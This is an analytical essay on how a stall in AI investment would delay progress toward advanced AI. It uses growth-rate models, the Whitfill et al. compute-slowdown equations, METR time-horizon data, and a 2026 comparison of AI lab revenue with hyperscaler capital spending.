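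Spending growth also seemed to matter less than other assumptions. Davidson tested each of his assumptions by moving it from a cautious value to an aggressive one. Spending growth was not among the seven that most affected the length of takeoff, which is a good reason to treat it simply. But he was comparing slow growth with fast growth, so the test can't show how much a fall in spending would matter.

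So far, the models have predicted progress that was too slow. Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040 with his preferred settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures forecasters. Adding an investment crash in 2024 or 2025 would have made the forecast worse. But the faster growth has also used up more of the hyperscalers' cash and required more borrowing, so the record is weaker support for ignoring a crash now.

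A modeler might also leave out crashes because nobody can predict when one will come. A simulation can still include them by giving each year a chance of a crash and running many times. If the chance were 10% a year, at least one crash would occur in 27% of three-year takeoffs and in 65% of ten-year ones. Choosing the yearly probability and deciding how far spending would fall are the difficult parts.

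Erdil and colleagues used a single planner to keep the model simple. They didn't want to make arbitrary choices about how AI companies compete, and a model with many companies is harder to solve. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, pointed out that the planner's choices would match those of a real market if markets were complete enough, leaving aside the benefits of research that spill over to others. In complete markets, people can insure against any event and borrow against any future income, so a lab whose revenue was two years late could borrow against it and carry on.

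Real lenders can't be sure the revenue will come, so they limit what they lend or ask someone else to guarantee the loan, as Anthropic's lenders did. GATE has no lenders or interest rates, and its planner can't go bankrupt because it owns everything.

The gap between GATE's projections and actual investment suggests that this matters. Even in the cautious version, investment is about 15% of world output in the first year, while actual AI capital spending was still below 1% in late 2026. Potlogea and Ho suggest possible explanations including future regulation, taxes on very high profits, the cost of robots and investors' tendency to follow one another. They don't list limits on borrowing, which are another obvious candidate.

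Golub recommended adding taxes and subsidies on investment to GATE to represent how private investors differ from the planner. He noted that they may invest more or less than the planner would. When one company may win most of the market, companies may invest too much at first to secure future monopoly profits. This overinvestment could later lead to a bust. A tax that rose sharply in bad years would crudely imitate lenders pulling back.

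### Why a range of growth rates can't stand in for a bust

Forecasters usually handle uncertainty by running a model many times with different settings. Davidson ran his 10,000 times, generally drawing each setting at random from a range between a cautious and an aggressive value. He also correlated the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, so they tended to be high or low together. This captures one feature of a bust, in which spending on chips, research and training would all weaken at once.

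But the method he used to draw the values produces only positive numbers, so the underlying trend in investment is upward in every run. If companies spend $1 trillion this year and spending grows by 10% to 40% a year, they will spend between $1.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion a year in five years. A fall to $500 billion is outside that range.

Allowing lower growth rates would help only partly, because a steady rate can't describe spending that rises and then falls. Compare two training budgets that both grow 64-fold in six years:

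| Year | Steady growth | Boom and bust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 |

The company that goes through a boom and bust and the company that grows steadily have the same average growth. If a breakthrough takes a budget of 20, the first company makes it in year 3 and the second in year 5. If it takes a budget of 50, both make it in year 6, but the first company gets close in year 3 and then has to wait. A model that assumes a steady rate can therefore be accurate about year 6 but badly wrong about the years before it.

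The two paths also leave companies in different financial positions. In year 3 of the boom, a company with a budget of 32 may have borrowed because it expected a much larger business in year 4. A company whose budget had grown steadily to 8 would have had less reason to borrow. The danger in year 4 comes from debt taken on earlier, which a model based only on the current year's growth rate leaves out.

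Steady growth also makes it easy to overlook the difference between chip production and the stock of chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that if production grows at a constant rate, the stock grows at that rate too, so a rough calculation can use either one. This doesn't work when production falls. Davidson's full simulation tracks both, so it could model this part of a bust if it were given a path of falling spending.

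### What a model would need

The simplest solution is to let the user choose the path of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* works with any path, including one that falls. This approach can show what a reversal would do, but not what would cause it or how likely it is. A model must include three things to produce a reversal itself.

The first is revenue that is separate from AI's value to society. A planner goes on investing as long as AI is worth more to the world than it costs, but a company can spend only what it earns and what others will give it. The second is investors who can change their minds. Epoch AI's essay on lead times already describes investors who expand in steps and reconsider after each one, and a model could let them cut back after a bad result as well as pause. The third is a limit on financing, which might look like this:

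most a company can spend = revenue + (share lenders will advance × revenue they expect next year)

Suppose a company spends as much as it can. Its revenue triples from $30 billion to $90 billion. Lenders expect revenue to triple again, to $270 billion, and lend the company that full amount. In the third year, revenue reaches only $135 billion.

| | Revenue ($ billion) | Expected next year ($ billion) | Share advanced | Spending ($ billion) |
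|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30 | 90 | 100% | 120 |
| Year 2 | 90 | 270 | 100% | 360 |
| Year 3, if lenders still expect revenue to triple | 135 | 405 | 100% | 540 |
| Year 3, if they now expect 50% growth | 135 | 203 | 100% | 338 |
| Year 3, if they also advance only half | 135 | 203 | 50% | 236 |

Revenue can grow by 50% and still disappoint lenders who expected it to grow faster. If they ignore the disappointment, spending also rises by half. If they lower their expectations, it falls by 6%. If they also become more cautious about lending, it falls by about a third. Spending can therefore fall while revenue grows when most of the money comes from these lenders.

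A social planner would count everything customers gain from AI. If they gained five times what they paid for it, AI would be worth $675 billion to them in the third year, far more than the $360 billion the company had just spent. The planner might well increase investment in the same year that a real company had to cut it.

The equation is easy to write, but its numbers are hard to choose because the current AI boom hasn't yet had a bust. The result depends heavily on how far expectations drop after one bad year and how much less lenders then advance, and neither can be measured yet. A modeler can therefore get almost any delay by choosing how severe to make the credit crunch. Potlogea and Ho had a related concern about GATE: the more bottlenecks they added to moderate its predictions, the more they had to ask whether they were forcing it to give the answer they wanted.

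## How long a delay a spending stall would cause

The growth identity shows how much later AI would reach a given level under any chosen path of spending. The delay depends mostly on whether algorithms keep improving while money is short.

### A two-year freeze

The growth rates that Davidson chose in 2023 for the years after wake-up can serve as an illustration, though not as a forecast. Spending on the largest training run grows by 97% a year, computing power per dollar by 25% and algorithmic efficiency by 31%. These are continuous rates, so they add up to 153% a year, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Without growth in spending, the total is 56% a year, or 0.24 orders of magnitude.

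Suppose spending freezes for two years and then grows at the old rate again, starting from where it stopped. Effective compute rises by 0.49 orders of magnitude during the freeze instead of 1.33. At full speed, developers need about 1.3 years to cover the missing 0.84, so AI reaches every later milestone about 1.3 years late. The general rule is:

delay = length of freeze × share of growth that came from spending

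Here the share is 63%, and 63% of two years is about 1.3.

If spending also halves at the start of the freeze and later regrows from the lower level, effective compute loses another 0.30 orders of magnitude. That adds less than half a year to the delay, bringing it to about 1.7 years. When budgets grow 2.6-fold a year, halving one undoes only about nine months of growth.

If spending never grows again, four orders of magnitude would take about 16 years instead of six. The six-year figure is optimistic, because spending growth would slow to 22% once a single training run couldn't take a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson's rough calculation allows for this slowdown and gives about eight years, without counting any help from AI with research.

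The slower phase also changes which kind of stall causes the longer delay. A two-year freeze then delays takeoff by only about 0.6 years, because spending wasn't contributing much. But halving the budget adds another 0.9 years, twice as much as in the fast phase, because developers recover more slowly.

### The same stall at 2026 growth rates

Spending has grown faster than Davidson assumed, but the gap is much larger for algorithmic progress. His figure of 31% means efficiency improves about 1.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI's central estimate is tenfold, with a range from twofold to 50-fold.

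The next table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's figures for training budgets (3.5-fold growth a year) and chips (1.49-fold).

| | Davidson's 2023 rates | Epoch AI's rates, algorithms improve 2× a year | Epoch AI's rates, algorithms improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending's share of growth | 63% | 53% | 32% |
| Delay from a two-year freeze | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| Delay if spending also halves | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
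| Four orders of magnitude with normal spending growth | 6 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| Four orders of magnitude if spending never grows again | 16 years | 8.4 years | 3.4 years |

In the last column, even a permanent freeze delays the end of takeoff by only about a year. That would support the view that a crash changes little, but only if labs keep improving their algorithms tenfold every year despite a sharp slowdown in their supply of new computing power.

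### Research would slow too

A spending stall would probably also slow the search for better algorithms, because labs pay for that research out of the same budgets. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces roughly 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency depends on cumulative research spending, so the effects of a freeze appear slowly. If yearly research spending normally grows by 25% but freezes for two years along with training budgets, the cumulative total still rises by 50% during the freeze, compared with 65% otherwise. Algorithms end up about 11% less efficient than they would have been, which adds only about a month to the delay.

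The delay keeps growing after the freeze ends, because research spending resumes its growth from the level of two years earlier. Three years later, slower research has added almost three months to the delay, and it eventually adds about five. The total delay approaches 1.7 years, even though spending never fell.

If chip research also freezes, everything that drives AI progress eventually falls two years behind, and so does AI. In this model, a two-year freeze can therefore delay AI by at most two years, provided that spending doesn't fall and normal growth resumes afterwards. The delay is between 1.3 and 2 years at Davidson's rates, and between 0.6 and 2 years at Epoch AI's central rates.

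### Chips that companies already own

During a stall, labs still have the chips they bought earlier. Suppose they buy chips with 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 units of computing power in five successive years, and each chip lasts five years. They then have 775 units in total. In the sixth year, purchases halve to 200 units and stay there.

| Year | Purchases | Compute stock | Stock if purchases had kept doubling |
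|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 775 | 775 |
| 6 | 200 | 950 | 1,550 |
| 7 | 200 | 1,100 | 3,100 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,200 | 6,200 |
| 9 | 200 | 1,200 | 12,400 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 24,800 |

The stock of chips keeps growing for three years because the chips that wear out come from the early years, when companies bought few. It stays flat in year 9, when the 200 units from year 4 wear out, and falls in year 10, when the 400 units from the last boom year wear out.

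A severe cut in purchases might not reduce the computing power in use until five years later. But by year 8, the stock is less than a fifth of what it would have been without the cut. A lab that planned to train a model five times as large could not do so with its old chips alone, even if they all still worked.

The purchases in this example are measured in computing power, not dollars. If companies halve their dollar spending while chips improve 1.49-fold a year, they buy about 300 units in year 6, 440 in year 7 and 660 in year 8. The stock reaches about 2,000 units in year 8 and doesn't fall afterwards, though it is only a third of what the boom would have produced.

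The real stock has been growing faster than the one in the example, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, about 70% of all working chips are less than a year old, so very few would wear out in the first years of a stall.

Companies can also get more work out of a given amount of computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from something else. Any part that came from better software could continue during a stall, but any part that came from better chip designs would require companies to buy new chips.

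### If better algorithms depend on more computing power

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a November 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, reaches longer delays because it assumes that algorithms improve only through experiments, which need chips. It has two basic equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*C* is the computing power used for training, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the computing power used for experiments. In the first equation, an AI's time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, λ measures how much more progress labs make when they run more experiments, and β measures how much harder improvements get to find as algorithms get better.

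Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If algorithms improve too fast for the growth in experiments, further improvements become harder to find and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the extra experiments speed progress up. The growth rate therefore settles at:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

The paper also assumes that labs divide their research computing between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. This gives:

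growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of computing power

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when a lab uses 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Time horizons and OpenAI's computing power both grew at steady rates in the years the paper covers, so γ must have stayed constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons.

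The paper puts γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With these values, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. If experiments also grow tenfold and produce better algorithms, the horizon eventually becomes almost eight times as long, so most of the benefit of more computing power depends on the second equation.

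### The test on Llama and Qwen models

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, a log-log graph of time horizon against training compute should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

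For most of the 30 data points, they estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope fitted the data well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the largest had less data for their size than they could have used. The paper adjusted for this by estimating the least compute a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same quality, which raised the R² to 0.949.

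This is decent evidence for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude, although two model families are a small sample. It doesn't test the second equation, because the algorithms within a family don't change. So there is little direct evidence that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to experiments, the assumption that makes the delay from a stall so long.

### Why slower growth can cost more than a pause

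The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. After 2030, computing power in the forecast keeps growing at the 2029–30 rate. The plans follow the past trend until about 2028 and then fall behind it. The delays are long even though OpenAI's computing power grows throughout this scenario.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks at 50% reliability | about 2 years |
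| Month-long tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

A pause delays every later milestone by the same amount of time. Slower growth delays more distant milestones by longer, because developers have to cover all of the remaining distance at the lower speed. For example, if progress stopped for two years from the start of 2028, every later milestone would arrive two years late. If progress instead continued at half speed from then on, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one expected at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late.

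| Original date | With a two-year pause | At half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 2030 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
| 2036 | 2038 | 2044 |

The required reliability greatly affects the length of the delay because AI can complete month-long tasks half the time well before it can complete them 80% of the time. More of the progress toward the 80% milestone therefore has to come after growth has slowed.

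Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to decline as computing power grew, the curve fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. The delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability then rose from two years to seven.

In the same model, if spending froze, cheaper chips alone would keep computing power growing at about a quarter of its former speed on a logarithmic scale, using Epoch AI's rates. A two-year freeze would then cause a delay of about 1.5 years, or 0.6 years if algorithms kept improving tenfold a year. A permanent freeze would make every remaining milestone take about four times as long to reach, or one and a half times as long if algorithms kept improving at that rate.

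The estimate of 1.5 years is probably too high for a short freeze, because algorithmic progress wouldn't slow down immediately. In the second equation, a lab with a fixed number of chips keeps finding improvements, but at a declining rate. The paper's forecasts leave out this transition to slower progress, which, according to the paper, should take months while computing power is still growing fast. It would take longer if that growth had almost stopped.

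### What the paper assumes away

The second equation leaves out research labor, so extra AI researchers in the model can't speed up progress without more chips for experiments. This rules out software-only acceleration. An appendix adds human researchers. If their number keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix doesn't include AI researchers, whose number could grow much faster.

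The model also leaves out the time between getting new chips and releasing an AI system trained on them, so the effects of a stall would appear later than it forecasts.

A harder problem is that computing power, research staff and training data all grew together before 2025, so we can't tell from their steady growth how much each contributed to progress. The same data also imply that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, but the uncertainty ranges from about twofold to 37-fold, almost as wide as Epoch AI's range. If the rate is 3.5-fold and algorithms keep improving through the stall, a two-year freeze would delay progress by about 0.9 years.

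### How later data compare

Time horizons have since grown faster than the paper's trend of doubling every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 131 days for data since 2023 and 196 days for its whole data set.

Some of this change depends on which tasks METR uses. With its older set of tasks, METR estimated 165 days for the period since 2023.

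If time horizons grew strictly in proportion to computing power, growth in computing power should have sped up as well. But Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that sales across the chip industry have grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023. Leading labs have been expanding faster than the industry, but Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also writes that growth in computing power has not accelerated, while growth in research labor has.

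He argues that labs have roughly doubled their pace this way without running short of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, in which extra labor barely helps unless computing power speeds up too. The paper's second equation is a claim of this kind. But he thinks a bottleneck could still appear later, and that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

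With faster progress, AI may also reach a milestone before the slowdown starts. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose the best model's horizon was 16 hours then. A month of work is about 167 hours, so month-long tasks were between three and four doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, AI would complete them half the time by about August 2027. At 196 days, the date would be early 2028. In OpenAI's plans, the slowdown starts around then, so it would hardly delay this milestone. It could still delay AI that completes longer tasks or is more reliable.

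AI may be much further behind on work outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 1.8 years if each took 131 days, or 2.7 years if each took 196 days. If Naam is right, AI that can do month-long projects inside a company is still far enough away that a stall could delay it substantially.

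METR's latest results also depend on the kind of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecast based on tasks that a computer can grade may therefore understate how much work would remain when a stall began.

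### Adding the risk of a stall to a forecast

Suppose a stall has a 15% chance of beginning in any given year. The chance of avoiding one for five years is 0.85⁵, or 44%, so the chance of at least one is 56%. If a stall causes a 1.3-year delay, and we ignore any second stall, the average delay is about 0.7 years.

The 15% is only an example. The next table shows the average delay over five years for other values.

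| Yearly chance of a stall | Chance of at least one in five years | Average delay if a stall costs 0.6 years | If it costs 1.3 years | If it costs 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1 years | 0.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 15% | 56% | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 83% | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |

The average delay of 0.7 years can mislead, because in the 15% example the delay is either zero or 1.3 years. Adjusting the whole forecast works better. Consider a forecast that gives AI a 50% chance of reaching some milestone within five years, spread evenly at ten percentage points per year. If a stall delays the milestone by 1.3 years, AI reaches it within five years only if it would otherwise have done so within 3.7, which lowers the chance to 37%. With a 56% chance of a stall and a 44% chance of none, the new forecast is about 43%.

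Chips already on order would shorten the delay. If they can support normal progress for the first two years of a stall, only a stall that begins in the first three years can delay a milestone due at the end of year five. The chance of a stall beginning in those three years is 39%, and the average delay falls to about half a year.

### Catching up after a stall

So far, spending has always resumed its old growth rate from the level where it stopped. If investors return with more money than that growth would provide, labs can make up some of the lost time.

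Algorithms and chips improve during a stall, so each dollar buys more when spending resumes. At Davidson's rates, after a two-year stall the same training budget buys about three times as much effective compute as it did at the start. A lab can then train a model with ten times the effective compute of its last pre-stall model by slightly more than tripling its budget. The next big improvement is cheaper than it was before the stall, which may help persuade investors.

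The 1.3-year delay already accounts for these savings, so they don't remove it by themselves. To catch up fully, spending has to rise to the level it would have reached without the freeze, about seven times the frozen budget.

| Spending after a two-year freeze | Lasting delay |
|---|---|
| Resumes its old growth rate | 1.3 years |
| Doubles at once, then resumes its old growth rate | 0.8 years |
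| Rises sevenfold at once, then resumes its old growth rate | none |

Spending could also catch up gradually. If it grew 3.5-fold a year after the freeze instead of 2.6-fold, it would take about seven years to return to its original path.

Research can catch up in a similar way. In Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, improvements are easier to find when algorithms are less advanced. If a lab's experiments returned to the scale they would have reached without a stall, its algorithms would improve faster than normal until they were back on their old path. But if experiments only started growing again at their old rate from a low level, algorithms would at first improve more slowly than before the stall, because researchers would already have found the easier improvements.

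Some improvements found during a stall might also help more than they first appear to, if their advantage grows with scale as the transformer's did. A lab might collect several such improvements in small experiments and get their full benefit in its first large training run after the stall. However, Davidson points out that some algorithms may work only at larger scale, and a lab that can't afford large experiments might reject them.

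How quickly spending can rebound also depends on suppliers. Chip manufacturers that canceled new factories during the stall can't suddenly supply seven times as many chips, and a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build. Much of an early rebound would therefore have to come from using existing chips for larger training runs.

A stall could make takeoff itself faster if the world's compute stock kept growing while the largest training run stayed the same size. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes how one company might buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and train a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. AI could then go through much of takeoff in a single step. Davidson notes that scaling up training runs earlier would prevent this by leaving less room for a sudden jump.

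In the example with 775 units of chips, the stock grows about 1.5-fold after purchases halve. If a lab later used that extra capacity for one larger training run, the run would shorten an eight-year takeoff by about half a year. That is less than the 1.3 years lost in a two-year freeze, so takeoff would still end later than it would have without the stall.

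## Whether AI revenue is catching up with spending

Spending is more likely to stall if revenue from customers doesn't begin to cover the cost of the chips and data centers that companies have already bought. In 2026 AI revenue grew by a larger percentage than spending, but spending grew by far more dollars.

### Spending and cash at the largest companies

Five companies were set to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX, which now includes the AI lab xAI, accounted for up to $88 billion of that. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects earlier figures for the other four companies from their accounts.

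| Capital spending ($ billion) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | about 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | up to 145 |
| Total | 141 | 219 | 360 | up to 740 |

The total grew by 55% in 2024 and 64% in 2025, and will grow by 106% in 2026 if the companies carry out their plans. It includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for years ending in June, so the growth rates are approximate.

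In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies spent more on capital than their operations brought in, so they had to draw on savings, lenders or shareholders. The exception was Microsoft, whose operations had generated almost $183 billion in its latest fiscal year.

### Two labs in different positions

OpenAI and Anthropic publish or leak enough figures to compare their revenue with their spending. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) give most of the results for July to September.

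| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | almost 3× | about 12× |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | about $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and some unusual costs. Anthropic's lead in revenue is partly due to accounting, because it counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

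OpenAI fits the funding-gap view well. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had previously forecast (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

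That tripling looks hard to achieve. OpenAI's annualized revenue, its latest monthly sales multiplied by 12, was about $50 billion at the end of November and hadn't risen in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If annualized revenue starts 2027 at that level and grows by the same percentage each month, it has to reach about $190 billion by December for the year's revenue to total $105 billion. If the year's revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and the company cut no costs, it would use $75 billion of cash instead of $40 billion.

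OpenAI's advertising revenue is still too small to help much. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August the company's advertising business was on track to earn $1 billion in a year. OpenAI has also had trouble closing a $20 billion funding round, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, it reported revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, as quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). An amended filing in November added third-quarter figures.

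Anthropic's net loss overstates the gap between its revenue and its spending. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge came from debt that investors can exchange for shares. That debt became worth more as Anthropic's valuation rose, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. Its operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

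Comparing Anthropic's revenue growth with the four large companies' spending growth gives a rough idea of how fast each has risen since 2023. The investment firm InterCapital put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four to annualize it, is $68 billion.

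| Growth during the year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.6× | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue | about 11× | 9× | 7.6× by the third quarter |

Anthropic's revenue has been growing faster than its computing costs, but that may be ending. Spending on computing and other AI infrastructure was 4.8 times as high in the third quarter as a year earlier. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If that rate continued for a year, revenue would be 4.7 times as high, so it would grow no faster than computing costs have. Operating expenses rose by 65% in the third quarter, but without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, they rose by about 46%, nearly the same rate as revenue.

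Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. It is now signing more long contracts. By the end of September it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly double the cloud commitments Kahn had reported from the first filing. It owes $69.8 billion of this by September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

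The first year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic's current annualized revenue. After that, they average about $116 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise at least 70% to cover these commitments, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic warns in the filing that it "cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", which is standard legal caution but matters more for a company with fixed bills this large.

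Anthropic could still survive a bad year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its November listing raised at least another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these would cover two years of the committed payments. OpenAI is much less able to absorb a revenue shortfall.

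### Counting each dollar once

The cloud companies' revenue also looks strong. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, brought in $33.2 billion in the third quarter, 48% more than a year earlier (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Azure also sells ordinary storage and computing, so this figure is an upper limit on its AI revenue.

Adding Azure's revenue to OpenAI's would count some money twice. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion that quarter. If Azure recorded all of that, its other customers paid $23.2 billion. OpenAI's customers paid $10 billion, so outside customers paid the two companies $33.2 billion in total, while their reported revenues add up to $43.2 billion.

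Investors also paid for part of Azure's growth. OpenAI's revenue, its adjusted operating loss and its bill from Microsoft were each between $10 billion and $11 billion in the quarter. Its revenue could cover either the Microsoft bill or its other costs, but not both. Azure's revenue rose by nearly $11 billion from a year earlier, and any of that increase that came from OpenAI could disappear if investors stopped funding OpenAI's losses.

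Future orders overlap in the same way. A lab's commitment to buy computing is also part of its supplier's order backlog, so one bankruptcy would remove both. Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for another $677 billion of services, 73% more than a year earlier, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

The safest method is to count only what final customers pay. By that measure, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $118 billion a year, which is OpenAI's annualized revenue plus four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This leaves out a lot, such as the advertising revenue Meta gains by using AI to choose which ads to show. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its advertising revenue AI produced.

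### How much revenue the equipment needs

An investment pays for itself if its revenue covers the wear on the equipment, the cost of running it and the return that investors require:

revenue needed each year = depreciation + operating costs + required return

Depreciation spreads the purchase price of equipment over its useful life. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers: $75 billion on chips and other short-lived equipment, the same share as in Microsoft's third-quarter spending, and $25 billion on buildings and power supply that last 20 years. Assume that electricity, staff and repairs cost $5 billion a year. Investors want a return of 15% a year on the money still tied up in the project. Because that money falls from $100 billion to zero, it averages $50 billion, and the return averages $7.5 billion a year.

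| $ billion a year | Chips last 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of chips | 25.00 | 18.75 | 12.50 |
| Depreciation of buildings and power | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Operating costs | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Required return | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Revenue needed | 38.75 | 32.50 | 26.25 |

The project needs almost 50% more revenue a year if chips last three years instead of six. Raising the required return from 15% to 20% matters less, adding $2.5 billion a year. A stricter method that spreads payments evenly, as a mortgage does, gives totals 8% to 10% higher. At Huang's upper estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the project would have two gigawatts of capacity and need $13 billion to $19 billion in revenue a year for each, which overlaps with Amodei's estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion.

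A company can report profits for years on a project that is losing money if it overestimates how long its chips will last. Suppose the project brings in $30 billion a year in revenue and the company assumes a six-year life for the chips. It reports an annual profit of $11.25 billion, well above the $7.5 billion that investors require. If the chips actually need replacing after three years, the project is losing $1.25 billion a year, and the company finds out when it has to write off half the purchase price.

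Nobody knows which chip lifetime is right. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), gives four to six years as the usual estimate. Lee and Greenbaum note that rents for Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips are still high enough to suggest a life of five or six years or more. They add that this could simply reflect a shortage of computing, in which case a stall would shorten the chips' useful life just when their owners most needed the income. In early December 2026, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

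### The same calculation for the whole industry

Wachter and Wachter's paper covers five companies, the four in the first table plus Oracle. Together they invested about $150 billion a year before the AI boom. If everything above that level is for AI, they will have put about $912 billion into AI over three years, with $76 billion in 2024, $231 billion in 2025 and $605 billion in 2026. To justify that investment, they need $239 billion of revenue a year if chips last six years, or $353 billion if chips last three.

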